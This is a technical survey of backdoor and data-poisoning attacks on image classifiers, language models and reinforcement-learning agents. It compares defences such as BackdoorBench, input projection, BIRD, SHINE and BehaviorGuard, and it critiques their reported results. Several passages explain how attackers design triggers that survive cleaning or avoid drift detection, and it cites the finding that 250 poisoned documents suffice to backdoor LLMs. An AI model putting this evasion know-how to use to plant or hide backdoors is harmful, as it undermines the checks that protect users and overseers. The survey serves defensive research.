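When the dataset size changes, convex polytope drops from first place to last and the clean-label backdoor moves from last to first. Two researchers who both report results "at 1%" could therefore reach opposite conclusions. These results come from running each attack in its original setting, but results also varied with dataset size when all four attacks ran under the benchmark's conditions.

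A fair comparison has to fix both the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset, so reporting a count instead of a percentage is not enough. Under the benchmark's conditions, 250 poisoned images gave feature collision a success rate of 93% when the victim trained on 2,500 images, but 14% when it trained on 25,000. For convex polytope, the success rate fell from 49% to 2%.

Language models seem to behave differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training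 text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Assuming that an attacker needs a fixed percentage would therefore badly underestimate the risk to the larger models.

A budget should also reflect how much data a real attacker could control. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The most common source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes would control 0.01% of the data.

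### The rules and the results

The benchmark sets the same limits for every attack. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a backdoor's patch may cover 5×5 pixels. The benchmark uses a fixed random seed to select the targets and the images to poison, so they are the same for every attack.

The CIFAR-10 tests use two kinds of victim. The first uses transfer learning. It takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either knows this network or has to craft the poison on another one. The second victim trains a whole network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Each test consists of 100 trials. Parallel tests use TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and allow 250 poisoned images. The from-scratch tests on TinyImageNet have only 25 trials, to save computing time.

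The next table gives the success rates. "Known" and "unknown" refer to the victim's network in transfer learning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
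| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the best attack on a known network, but on CIFAR-10 its success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% when the network is unknown. The hidden-trigger backdoor reaches 9.5%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful and may not be real, because the appendix reports only 4% for that attack. The appendix also gives lower figures for three other attacks. Witches' Brew has the highest success rate on CIFAR-10 when the network is trained from scratch, as its design would suggest.

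When the victim trains from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeds in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and Witches' Brew in 8 (32%), a difference that could easily be chance. The from-scratch results for TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 also measure different things. On TinyImageNet, the victim trains the same type of network that the attacker used, while the CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three types. For Witches' Brew, that average combines 45% on the attacker's own type with 25% and 8% on the other two. The benchmark therefore gives no single ranking of the attacks, and its designers don't claim one.

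The low scores against unknown networks also depend on the rule that the attacker crafts the poison on a single network. In a separate test with 250 poisoned images instead of 25, feature collision succeeded against unknown networks 17% of the time when the attacker used one network and 69% when the attacker used several. A benchmark's rules can therefore lead readers to underestimate how dangerous an attack would be if the attacker had modestly more resources.

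Both backdoors scored under 3% on CIFAR-10 when the models were trained from scratch. This result applies to attackers who can make only faint changes to the images and can't change the labels, so it doesn't show that backdoors in general are weak. The comparison with the triggerless attacks is also a little unfair, since a backdoor has to work on a whole class of images and a triggerless attack has to work on only one image.

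### BackdoorBench: adding the defences

The 2021 benchmark compares attacks on image classifiers but does not test defences. The researchers who designed the attacks tested some defences, each in their own way. Geiping and colleagues found that only strong differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence training, gave even partial protection against Witches' Brew. Aghakhani and colleagues found that one filter could stop Bullseye Polytope completely, but it had to discard 5% of the training data to remove the 1% that was poisoned.

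In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences, using five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four types of network and four image datasets. They covered 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. Some of the gaps are probably unavoidable, because certain defences rely on a kind of layer that not every network has.

A defence can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the classifier. Wu and colleagues combine the two in one score:

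defence effectiveness = (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in accuracy) / 2

A rise in either the attack success rate or accuracy counts as zero. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 91%, it scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, but so does one that lowers both by the same amount, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

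The benchmark also measured how often the defended classifier gives a triggered image its correct label. This matters because a classifier that no longer mistakes a triggered stop sign for a speed limit sign might still mistake it for something else. Defences recovered the correct label less often on datasets with more classes.

Most defences easily stopped BadNets and kept the classifier's accuracy close to its original level. Most worked poorly on all four datasets against Blended, another old attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image instead of adding a patch. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler datasets. In the January 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues singled out ANP, which removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. It did very well on those three datasets and much worse on Tiny ImageNet. They judged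 two early methods for spotting poisoned examples, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, ineffective on every dataset.

A higher poisoning rate sometimes made an attack easier to stop. A defence called ABL collects the examples that a network learns fastest, on the assumption that these are poisoned, and then trains the network to unlearn them. Against one clean-label attack, all 500 examples it collected were clean when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were poisoned when the rate was 10%.

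Retraining on clean images also worked better at the higher poisoning rate, but for a different reason. A network trained with 5% poison already classified 99% of those clean images correctly, so retraining hardly changed it. A network trained with 10% poison classified only 92% correctly, so retraining made larger corrections, which also disrupted the backdoor. A defence tested only at a high poisoning rate may therefore look more effective than it is.

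Many defences also needed the right settings. For those that remove neurons, the removal threshold strongly affected both the backdoor and the classifier's accuracy.

### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that these problems were still common. About 73% of the papers relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Only 58% considered an adaptive attack. *SoK* also points out that BackdoorBench covers neither adaptive attacks nor the time a defence takes to run.

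They then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 defences. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which is applied before training, worked well. It kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and the classifier's accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. Every other defence either left the backdoor working or destroyed the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, classifiers defended by Metasift were only about 12% accurate. NAD, which uses a retrained copy of the network to correct the original, did best overall on CIFAR-100 but badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The ranking of defences therefore changes with the dataset as much as the ranking of attacks does.

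Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably understates what some defences can do. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor would often have to use the defaults too, because they would have no attack success rate to tune against. The results also depended heavily on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for over half of the defences.

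The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and few teams could repeat them for every new defence. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, so researchers can compare a new defence with existing ones without rerunning them all.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026) question how these tests measure a classifier's ordinary performance. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, they tested six methods for removing a backdoor from a finished classifier and looked at each class separately. On CIFAR-100, ANP reduced BadNets' success rate to 5.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. With 100 equal classes, that loss lowers overall accuracy by just 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can hide a loss completely. In another test, the D3 method almost eliminated the backdoor and raised overall accuracy by 0.7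 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 25 points.

In the first example, the damaged class was the one the attacker wanted the trigger to produce. A defender can't rely on this, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the attacker's class was never the worst affected.

The attack success rate can also mislead. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which backdoors that seemed gone after a repair were still in the network and could be reactivated. A single test immediately after the repair would not detect them.

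## Input cleaning with a proof, and the attack outside its assumptions

Many tests of image defences leave out adaptive attacks, which can defeat even a defence with a mathematical proof. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to clean an agent's observations before the policy receives them, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent then performs almost as well under attack as it would without one. Three years later, Rathbun and colleagues defeated this defence with an adaptive attack whose trigger breaks one of the assumptions.

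### Keeping only the normal directions

The defence is for someone who has downloaded a finished policy and can't afford to train another. The defender first runs the policy somewhere free of triggers, such as a closed test track for a car, and records its observations. Each observation is a list of D numbers. The defender then calculates the d directions in which these observations vary most, which Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace. The defender replaces every new observation with the closest point in the safe subspace (its projection) and passes that to the unchanged policy.

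Suppose a car has two speed sensors that always agree. Its clean observations are points such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which all lie on one line. The defender projects any other point onto that line by averaging the two readings. The table shows what happens to three triggers when the true observation is (2, 2).

| Trigger adds | Observation with trigger | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
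| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| (48, 48) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |

The first trigger disappears, and the second loses part of its effect. The third keeps its full effect, even if the car could never reach a speed of 50, because the safe subspace is the whole line, including points that never occur in normal driving.

Bharti and colleagues show how one triggered step can do lasting damage, using a task much like the earlier one with a return of 99 but with two-dimensional observations. A false observation at the start sends the agent right, where it earns a single reward of 1, instead of left, where it earns nothing at first but far more in the long run. The agent can't go back. Its first reward is higher than usual, so an owner who checked only immediate rewards would see nothing wrong. Projection restores the true observation, so the agent goes left.

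### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the cleaned policy under attack with the best policy in a clean environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p the cleaned policy's return is lower by at most

L√v / (1 − γ)² + ε

Here v is the total variance of clean observations along the discarded directions, and L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation. The first term comes from discarding some genuine information, and it remains however much clean data the defender collects. The second, ε, comes from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample.

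The proof also considers a third possible loss, the effect of the trigger after cleaning, and shows that it is exactly zero. If P is the projection, s the true observation and f a trigger that lies entirely in the discarded directions, then

P(s + f) = P(s) + P(f) = P(s)

The policy therefore receives the same input with or without the trigger. This holds even if the attacker changes the trigger at each step based on everything that has happened so far.

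The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, and triggered observations are not too large on average.
- The policy changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L.
- Clean observations stay within a fixed range along the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare.
- The downloaded policy is optimal when no trigger is present.
- The defender has trigger-free observations and knows how many directions to keep.

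The guarantee also requires that the trigger change only what the agent observes, not the real situation. It therefore doesn't cover BackdooRL or SCAB, where the trigger is an opponent actually standing still.

The defender can make ε as small as necessary by collecting more clean observations, each from a separate episode. The number required is

n ≥ C × d(D + log(2/p)) × (BLK²M)² / (g²(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

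The most important quantity is g, the gap between the variances along the last direction kept and the first direction discarded. If g is small, the defender can easily confuse the two directions. M is the largest variance in any direction, B limits the average size of a triggered observation, K measures how extreme clean observations can be, and C is a constant. Halving either ε or g requires four times as many observations. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many.

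The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. At γ = 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100, and the first term of the bound is 10,000 × L√v. If L is 1 and the two speed sensors disagree slightly, so that √v is 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of 100, which is the entire return. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that.

### The original experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, using policies they poisoned themselves. In Boxing, the agent observed 32 numbers from the game's memory instead of the screen. The trigger set one of these numbers, which was always 0 in normal play, to 255, which made the agent walk up to its opponent and let itself be hit. In Breakout, the agent observed the last four screens, or 28,224 pixel values. The trigger was a 6×6-pixel square near the top left, which made the agent stand still.

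In both games, the trigger greatly reduced the return, and cleaning restored it to normal once the defender had enough clean observations. In Boxing, 24 or fewer were enough. For Breakout, Bharti and colleagues tried between 2,048 and 36,864. Each result is an average over four trials of five episodes, which is a small sample, but the effect was large.

The theorem doesn't explain why so few observations were enough. On Breakout, the defender kept about 20,000 directions, so d × D alone is over 560 million. The other factors are unknown, but they would probably increase the required number of observations further.

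Keeping too few directions removed information the policy needed to play, while keeping too many let part of the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues recommend stopping just before the first sharp drop in variation, which came after 24 directions in Boxing. A defender can find this drop without knowing anything about the attack.

These triggers were easy cases for the defence. The Boxing trigger used a number that never varied in clean play, so it lay entirely in a direction the defence discards, as the theorem assumes.

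### Triggers that survive cleaning

The first reported failure came two years later, in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), where the trigger was a missing tile in Breakout's wall. A tile is almost never missing from that spot in normal play, but the screen otherwise looked ordinary. Cleaning removed a white square in the corner, as in the original experiments, but left the missing tile visible, and the agent's return did not recover. Changing the number of directions made little difference. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent, although it took only about two hours in the tests for *BehaviorGuard*.

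Vyas and colleagues picked a trigger that looked normal, and Rathbun and colleagues went further by designing one to defeat the defence. They used Q-Incept, the attack that works within reward limits, on agents playing Q\*bert, and tried a range of cut-offs for which directions to keep.

Against an ordinary checkerboard trigger, the best cut-off kept the agent's return high and reduced the attack success rate to 18%, compared with the 100% Q-Incept normally reaches on this game. A real defender would probably see a higher rate because, as with the image defences, they could not measure attack success when choosing the cut-off.

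Against the trigger designed to evade the defence, no cut-off gave both a low attack success rate and a high return. Keeping the cut-off secret would therefore probably not have helped.

The attack violated the assumption that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. Some of the trigger remained after cleaning, and the policy still reacted to it. The assumption was already slightly wrong for the ordinary trigger, which left a visible mark in the corner of the cleaned screen. The test covered only one game, but one counterexample shows that the defence doesn't stop every trigger.

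Rathbun and colleagues also conclude that they have demonstrated the shortcomings of BIRD, a defence by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) that tries to detect and remove backdoors from finished policies, but neither their main text nor their appendix reports an experiment on it. Their general argument, that an attacker can choose a trigger to suit the defence, may well apply to BIRD, but evading a different defence doesn't show that it does. *BehaviorGuard* later found that BIRD was less effective against a reward-limited attack, restoring 64% of the lost performance instead of 88%.

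### What the proof still covers

Rathbun and colleagues call the projection defence "broken". That is fair if the attacker can choose any trigger, but the theorem is still correct because their trigger violates its assumptions.

A defender can check only some of the assumptions. Clean observations show how much variation the projection discards and whether there is a clear gap between the directions. But the attacker chooses the trigger, and clean observations can't show where it lies, so the defender can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

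The guarantee still covers any false observation that lies entirely outside normal variation, such as a change to an unused input. It holds whether the attacker planted the backdoor by changing rewards, relabelling actions or editing the policy's weights. This makes the defence useful against careless attackers and forces others to find triggers that survive cleaning.

*ORAN-DEFEND* used an agent that controls a mobile radio network to test how much the trigger's direction matters. Each observation had 160 numbers, and the defender kept 20 directions. When the triggers lay entirely outside the safe subspace, cleaning restored 100% of the lost return under all four attacks. The next table shows the results without that restriction. The middle column gives the size of the trigger's component outside the safe subspace, relative to the whole trigger.

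| Attack (adapted version) | Part outside the safe subspace | Lost return restored |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

By this measure, the trigger (2, 0) in the two-sensor example scores 71%, because cleaning removes (1, −1), which has length √2, and the whole trigger has length 2. A trigger can therefore score well above 50% even when cleaning leaves a large part of it in place.

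The pattern fits the theory, although four attacks are too few to rule out other factors. The SleeperNets figure is uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 7.5% for what appears to be the same test. The perfect scores don't show that cleaning preserves the information an agent needs for a harder task. The agent has only two actions and the same one is always right, so a policy that ignored its observations could score just as well.

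The defence can also fail if its data is not clean. When 10% of the observations used to find the safe subspace contained the trigger, the restored return under BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal. Triggers that lay entirely outside the original safe subspace did not cause this problem.

### How a defender could respond

One response is to replace the flat subspace with a more flexible description of normal observations. In the two-sensor example, the description could include the fact that the car's speed never exceeds 10, so (50, 50) would no longer count as normal. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can learn such limits. In the *ORAN-DEFEND* experiments, an autoencoder trained only on clean observations restored at least 94% of the lost return under every attack, including the three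 that had largely defeated projection. But the experiments used the same easy task, and the theorem for projection doesn't apply to an autoencoder.

A defender can also monitor the policy's neurons instead of its input. Vyas and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding lava, with a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when some of the lava squares formed a cross. They recorded how strongly the neurons normally responded and raised an alarm when too many responses were unusually high or low. Their best detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. The detector only warns of an attack, so a person or a backup system still has to take over.

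That result is also somewhat optimistic. Vyas and colleagues trained the detector only on clean episodes, but they needed triggered episodes to choose the best setting from nine versions with 80 alarm levels each. A real defender would have to choose without them. These experiments also did not test the autoencoder or the neuron detector against triggers designed to evade them, which is the test that projection failed.

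## BehaviorGuard and its rivals: defences compared on the same poisoned agents

A defender can protect a finished policy by cleaning its observations, by reconstructing the trigger and training the agent to ignore it, or by overriding the policy's actions when they look wrong. *BehaviorGuard*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2026, reports scores for all three approaches on nine tasks in one table. Most of the rival defences' scores seem to come from older papers, converted to a new scale, and not from new tests on the same agents, so the table is probably not the common test that research on agents has lacked.

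### BIRD: searching for what the agent overvalues

Chen and colleagues designed BIRD for a defender who has the policy, its value network and a trigger-free copy of the environment. It exploits a side effect of reward tampering. An attacker who rewards the agent for obeying the trigger also teaches the value network that obeying it leads to a high return. BIRD therefore searches for a pattern Δ that makes the agent take actions with the highest possible estimated return:

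maximise 𝔼[ Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value network's estimate for action a in state s. Penalties favour small, compact patterns, because scattered noise can also raise the estimate.

The defender then adds the pattern to every observation and checks what happens to the real score:

φ = (score with the pattern − score without it) / largest possible difference

A pattern that raises a clean agent's estimates should help the agent or make little difference, because those estimates are roughly right. A backdoored agent's estimates are wrong about the trigger, so its score should fall sharply. BIRD divides the change in score by the largest possible difference between scores, and reports a backdoor if the result, φ, is −0.9 or lower. For example, if scores can differ by at most 300 and the pattern lowers the score from 298 to 8, φ is −290/300, or about −0.97.

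To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger pattern. It then retrains the policy on genuine rewards, with the pattern sometimes present. During retraining, it limits how far the agent's behaviour can change when the pattern is absent. The reset matters because the reconstructed pattern may differ from the real trigger. On Q\*bert, agents retrained after a reset scored 12,694 when the real trigger was present, while agents retrained without one scored 0.

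Under the SleeperNets attack, a triggered state can be worth far less than the same state without the trigger, so a search for high values could lead away from the trigger. This may be less of a problem in practice. *Plan2Cleanse* tested BIRD on Breakout agents poisoned with SleeperNets, and BIRD raised their score under attack from 16.3 to 19.9, compared with 22.9 when no trigger was present.

Chen and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on Space Invaders. In one, the attacker kept the policy's weights small so that no neuron would stand out. BIRD still raised the score under attack from 170 to 512, close to the 582 of normal play. In the other, the attacker varied the trigger's shape and position, but the backdoor hardly worked even without a defence.

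### SHINE: learning from lost games

BIRD needs an environment that the attacker can't reach. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, argue that this is often unrealistic, since anyone may be able to use the same simulator or drive on the same road. Their defence works with recordings of the agent in an environment where the trigger may appear:

1. Train a model to predict the result of each recorded game, and use it to find the steps that contributed most to the defeats.
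2. At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. Whatever has to stay visible is probably the trigger.
3. Retrain the agent in the same environment, and limit how far its behaviour can change when the reconstructed trigger is absent.

If a Breakout agent keeps moving left when the ball and bricks disappear from its screen, but stops when a patch in the corner disappears, the patch is probably causing the movement.

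Yuan and colleagues prove that retraining can't make the agent worse in the attacked environment, and that any loss in clean play stays within a limit. The proof relies on the largest change in the agent's behaviour in any state, but their method constrains only the average change. It could therefore allow a large change in a few states.

SHINE can respond only after an attack has done damage. Yuan and colleagues found that 20 failed games were enough to identify the trigger. That many failures would be acceptable in Pong but not in a car, and they acknowledge that triggering the attack could do serious harm in critical applications. SHINE's results are also in some doubt, because *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failure to reproduce the improvements despite using the official code and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author.

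### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

In competitive games, the trigger can be a sequence of an opponent's moves, which leaves no fixed patch to reconstruct. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains an opponent to find such sequences. The opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps, then stands still for 50 more while the defender watches the suspect agent. The opponent gets more reward the worse the suspect does. If a humanoid robot falls over, or an ant-like robot's score drops far below its usual range, the defender treats the opponent's preceding moves as a possible trigger.

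Guo and colleagues tested 50 poisoned and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent. Starting from random conditions, the search found a trigger at least 11.6% of the time with the ant-like robots and 36.6% with the humanoids. It never found one in a clean agent, so repeating the search separated the two groups perfectly. At a success rate of 11.6%, a defender would need 38 independent attempts for a 99% chance of finding a trigger.

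PolicyCleanse repairs the agent by replacing its bad actions in the recorded failures with better ones, then training it to imitate the corrected games. This raised the agent's win rate by at least three percentage points more than the fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues proposed alongside BackdooRL.

### BehaviorGuard: watching the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard does not look for the trigger at all. The defender runs the policy without a trigger and records the average probability μₖ of each action k and its standard deviation σₖ. During later play, the drift score at step t measures how unusual the current probabilities pₜ,ₖ are:

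driftₜ = ½ × Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent at the crossing normally assigns an average probability of 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to accelerating, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a drift score of ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If the trigger reverses them to 0.05 and 0.95, both are 17 standard deviations from their averages, and the score is ½ × (17² + 17²) = 289.

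The thresholds also come from clean runs. A step counts as suspicious if its drift score is above the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 1 in 20 clean steps counts as suspicious. BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five suspicious steps in a row. It then swaps each action for a reference action with probability one half. To judge a whole run, it combines the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean play, and again sets the threshold at the 95th percentile.

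The averages don't depend on the state, so BehaviorGuard can miss a common action taken in the wrong state. Suppose an agent moves left with near certainty half the time and right the other half. Each action then has a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so either confident choice has a drift score of 1. A backdoor that makes the agent move left at the wrong moment also scores 1, so no threshold on single steps can separate it from normal play. Because of the five-step delay, one burst of acceleration at the crossing could also cause a crash before BehaviorGuard reacts.

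In competitive games, the pattern is reversed. A clean agent's drift scores vary widely because its opponents do, while a BackdooRL agent's scores are unusually uniform. BehaviorGuard therefore also measures how abruptly the distribution of scores changes. With false alarms held at 1%, this version detected 88% to 92% of attacks, compared with 45% to 52% without the extra measure. It is unclear how the formula applies to these games, because it requires a list of action probabilities and the robots' actions are continuous. The paper leaves an extension to continuous actions for future work.

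### Can reference actions go by the clock?

The reference action is the one the agent most often took at the same time step in clean runs. At step 300, BehaviorGuard looks up entry 300 in a list of these actions, regardless of where the ball is. When BehaviorGuard reaches the end of the list, it starts again from the beginning.

Taking actions from the list could work if every episode unfolded the same way, but clean Breakout scores had a standard deviation of 125 around a mean of 445, so the episodes clearly differed. If the trigger stays on the screen and the policy always responds with the attacker's action, then once BehaviorGuard intervenes, about half the actions are the attacker's and half come from the list. Neither kind depends on where the ball is, so the agent should miss it often.

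BehaviorGuard nevertheless reports a score of 518 on poisoned Breakout. The trigger may have been absent for much of each game, leaving the policy free to play normally, but the paper doesn't report how often it appeared. The score is also higher than the 465 that the defended agent got without a trigger, and a gap that large over 1,000 episodes is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes scores above the clean level to "regularization effects", which is hard to reconcile with a defence that does no training.

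### The comparison table

The comparison also includes two defences from image recognition. STRIP blends an input with other inputs and flags it if the model's output hardly changes. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small patch that forces the model to give a particular output.

The table below shows average scores on Breakout and win rates in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one humanoid robot tries to get past another. The Breakout agents carry backdoors from TrojDRL, and the You-Shall-Not-Pass agents carry backdoors from BackdooRL.

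| Defence | Breakout, clean | Breakout, trigger | You-Shall-Not-Pass, clean | You-Shall-Not-Pass, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| Ordinary retraining | 435 | 309 | 37.3% | 27.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | – | – |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 | – | – |
| Input projection | 212 | 221 | – | – |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 48.4% | 47.2% |
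| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 51.0% | 47.8% |

At face value, SHINE is the best defence on Breakout, and BehaviorGuard is slightly ahead in the competitive game. Input projection, the defence from the previous section that has a proof, more than halves the agent's score even without an attack.

However, the rivals' clean Breakout scores match rescaled older results almost exactly. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests, an undefended agent scored 298 and one with input projection scored 142. Multiplying 142 by 445.3/298 gives 212.2, the figure in *BehaviorGuard*. The next table repeats this calculation for other defences, using undefended scores of 298 from Chen and colleagues and 22.33 from Yuan and colleagues.

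| Defence | Older clean score | Older score, rescaled | Score in *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 142 | 212.2 | 212.2 |
| BIRD | 320 | 478.2 | 478.2 |
| SHINE | 25.35 | 505.5 | 505.5 |
| STRIP | 23.91 | 476.8 | 476.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.66 | 252.5 | 252.5 |
| Ordinary retraining | 21.82 | 435.1 | 435.1 |

The scores under attack follow a similar pattern. BIRD recovered 90% of the lost score in its own test, and 90% of the way from 33.1 to 445.3 is 404.1, close to the reported 404.0. For SHINE, 28.63 × 445.3/22.33 gives the reported 570.9. Yuan and colleagues have no results for Seaquest, and the SHINE row in *BehaviorGuard* is also missing them.

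New experiments would be very unlikely to produce so many matches. The paper doesn't mention a conversion and describes ordinary retraining as carried out "under the same environment and training budget". There may be an explanation, but without one, the table is not good evidence of how these defences perform on the same poisoned agents.

The conversion also hides large differences between the attacks. Undefended agents lost 97% of their score when Chen and colleagues showed the trigger in every state, but 27% when Yuan and colleagues showed it only some of the time. The undefended agents in *BehaviorGuard* lost 93%, so SHINE's 571 suggests that it recovered from a far more damaging attack than the one it faced. The games probably differed in length too, since *Plan2Cleanse* had to stop Breakout after 550 steps to match SHINE's published scores.

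### Reward-limited attacks and running times

*BehaviorGuard* also compares the three main defences on other attacks, using the share of lost performance that each one restores:

recovery = (defended score − poisoned score) / (clean score − poisoned score)

A value of 1 means full recovery, and a value above 1 means the defended agent did better under attack than an undefended agent without a trigger.

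| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Reward-limited attack | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger spread over four screens | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Trigger in the actions of cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The first row averages the scores from the main comparison, so it has the same problem. The reward-limited results can't be conversions of those in the original BIRD and SHINE papers, because the attack is newer than both defences. They may well be new measurements, but the drops from 0.88 to 0.64 and from 1.07 to 0.72 are still relative to figures that probably came from elsewhere. The averages also don't all cover the same games.

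The designers' explanation is that the attack hides the unusual rewards that BIRD and SHINE rely on. This makes sense for BIRD, because smaller false rewards should distort the value network less, but it makes less sense for SHINE, which looks at games the finished agent lost. Reward limits restrict what the attacker can write during training, but the agent's real score still falls when the trigger appears.

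The running times look more reliable. They cover four single-agent tasks, with 1,000 episodes of play after any preparation. The totals here include the time spent playing, which the published totals for BIRD and SHINE leave out.

| Defence | Preparation | Play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 min | 14 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 19 min | 16 min | 35 min |
| BIRD | 80 min | 14 min | 94 min |
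| Input projection | 56 min | 77 min | 133 min |
| SHINE | 405 min | 14 min | 419 min |

BehaviorGuard is the fastest to set up, but it slows play by about 18%, whereas a retrained policy runs at normal speed. At these rates, BIRD would take less total time than BehaviorGuard after about 25,000 episodes.

The designers acknowledge that BehaviorGuard depends on clean baselines, which may need recalibrating when opponents or policies change. They leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. Such an attacker could choose a target action that the agent already takes often, or show the trigger for four steps at a time.

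### Plan2Cleanse: simulating before acting

*Plan2Cleanse* offers a better way to choose a replacement action if the defender has a simulator. Before deployment, it searches for sequences of opponent moves that make the suspect agent do badly, and explores the most damaging sequences further. During play, if the opponent's move is close to a known trigger, the defence simulates several possible replies from the current state and picks the one with the highest return.

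With up to 1,000 episodes per search, *Plan2Cleanse* found a trigger in 99.7% of searches on the humanoid robots, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse. On the ant-like robots, *Plan2Cleanse* reached 94.6% and PolicyCleanse 59.5%, barely more than the 58.6% for random moves. The hardest case was a simulated mobile network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, where *Plan2Cleanse* succeeded 73.5% of the time and PolicyCleanse 12.1%.

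Finding triggers more often did not always lead to better protection. On the humanoids, *Plan2Cleanse* raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. On the ants, PolicyCleanse did better, with 40.3% against 31.3%. The 53.3% on the humanoids also exceeds a clean agent's 47.0%, which suggests that planning ahead improves play in general. Testing a clean agent with the same planner would show how much of the gain comes from countering the backdoor.

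Planning also takes a lot of computation. Each replacement on the humanoids requires about 2,000 simulated steps. In the mobile network, where the planner looks only one step ahead, a replacement takes 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system.

### PolicyGuard: scoring single steps

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) present a detector that needs only the agent's observations and actions. They train a statistical model, a Gaussian process, on 20,000 clean episodes, and its uncertainty is higher for behaviour unlike those episodes. Because the model needs a complete episode, PolicyGuard joins the steps so far to the endings of stored episodes, then averages the uncertainty over these combinations, leaving out extreme values.

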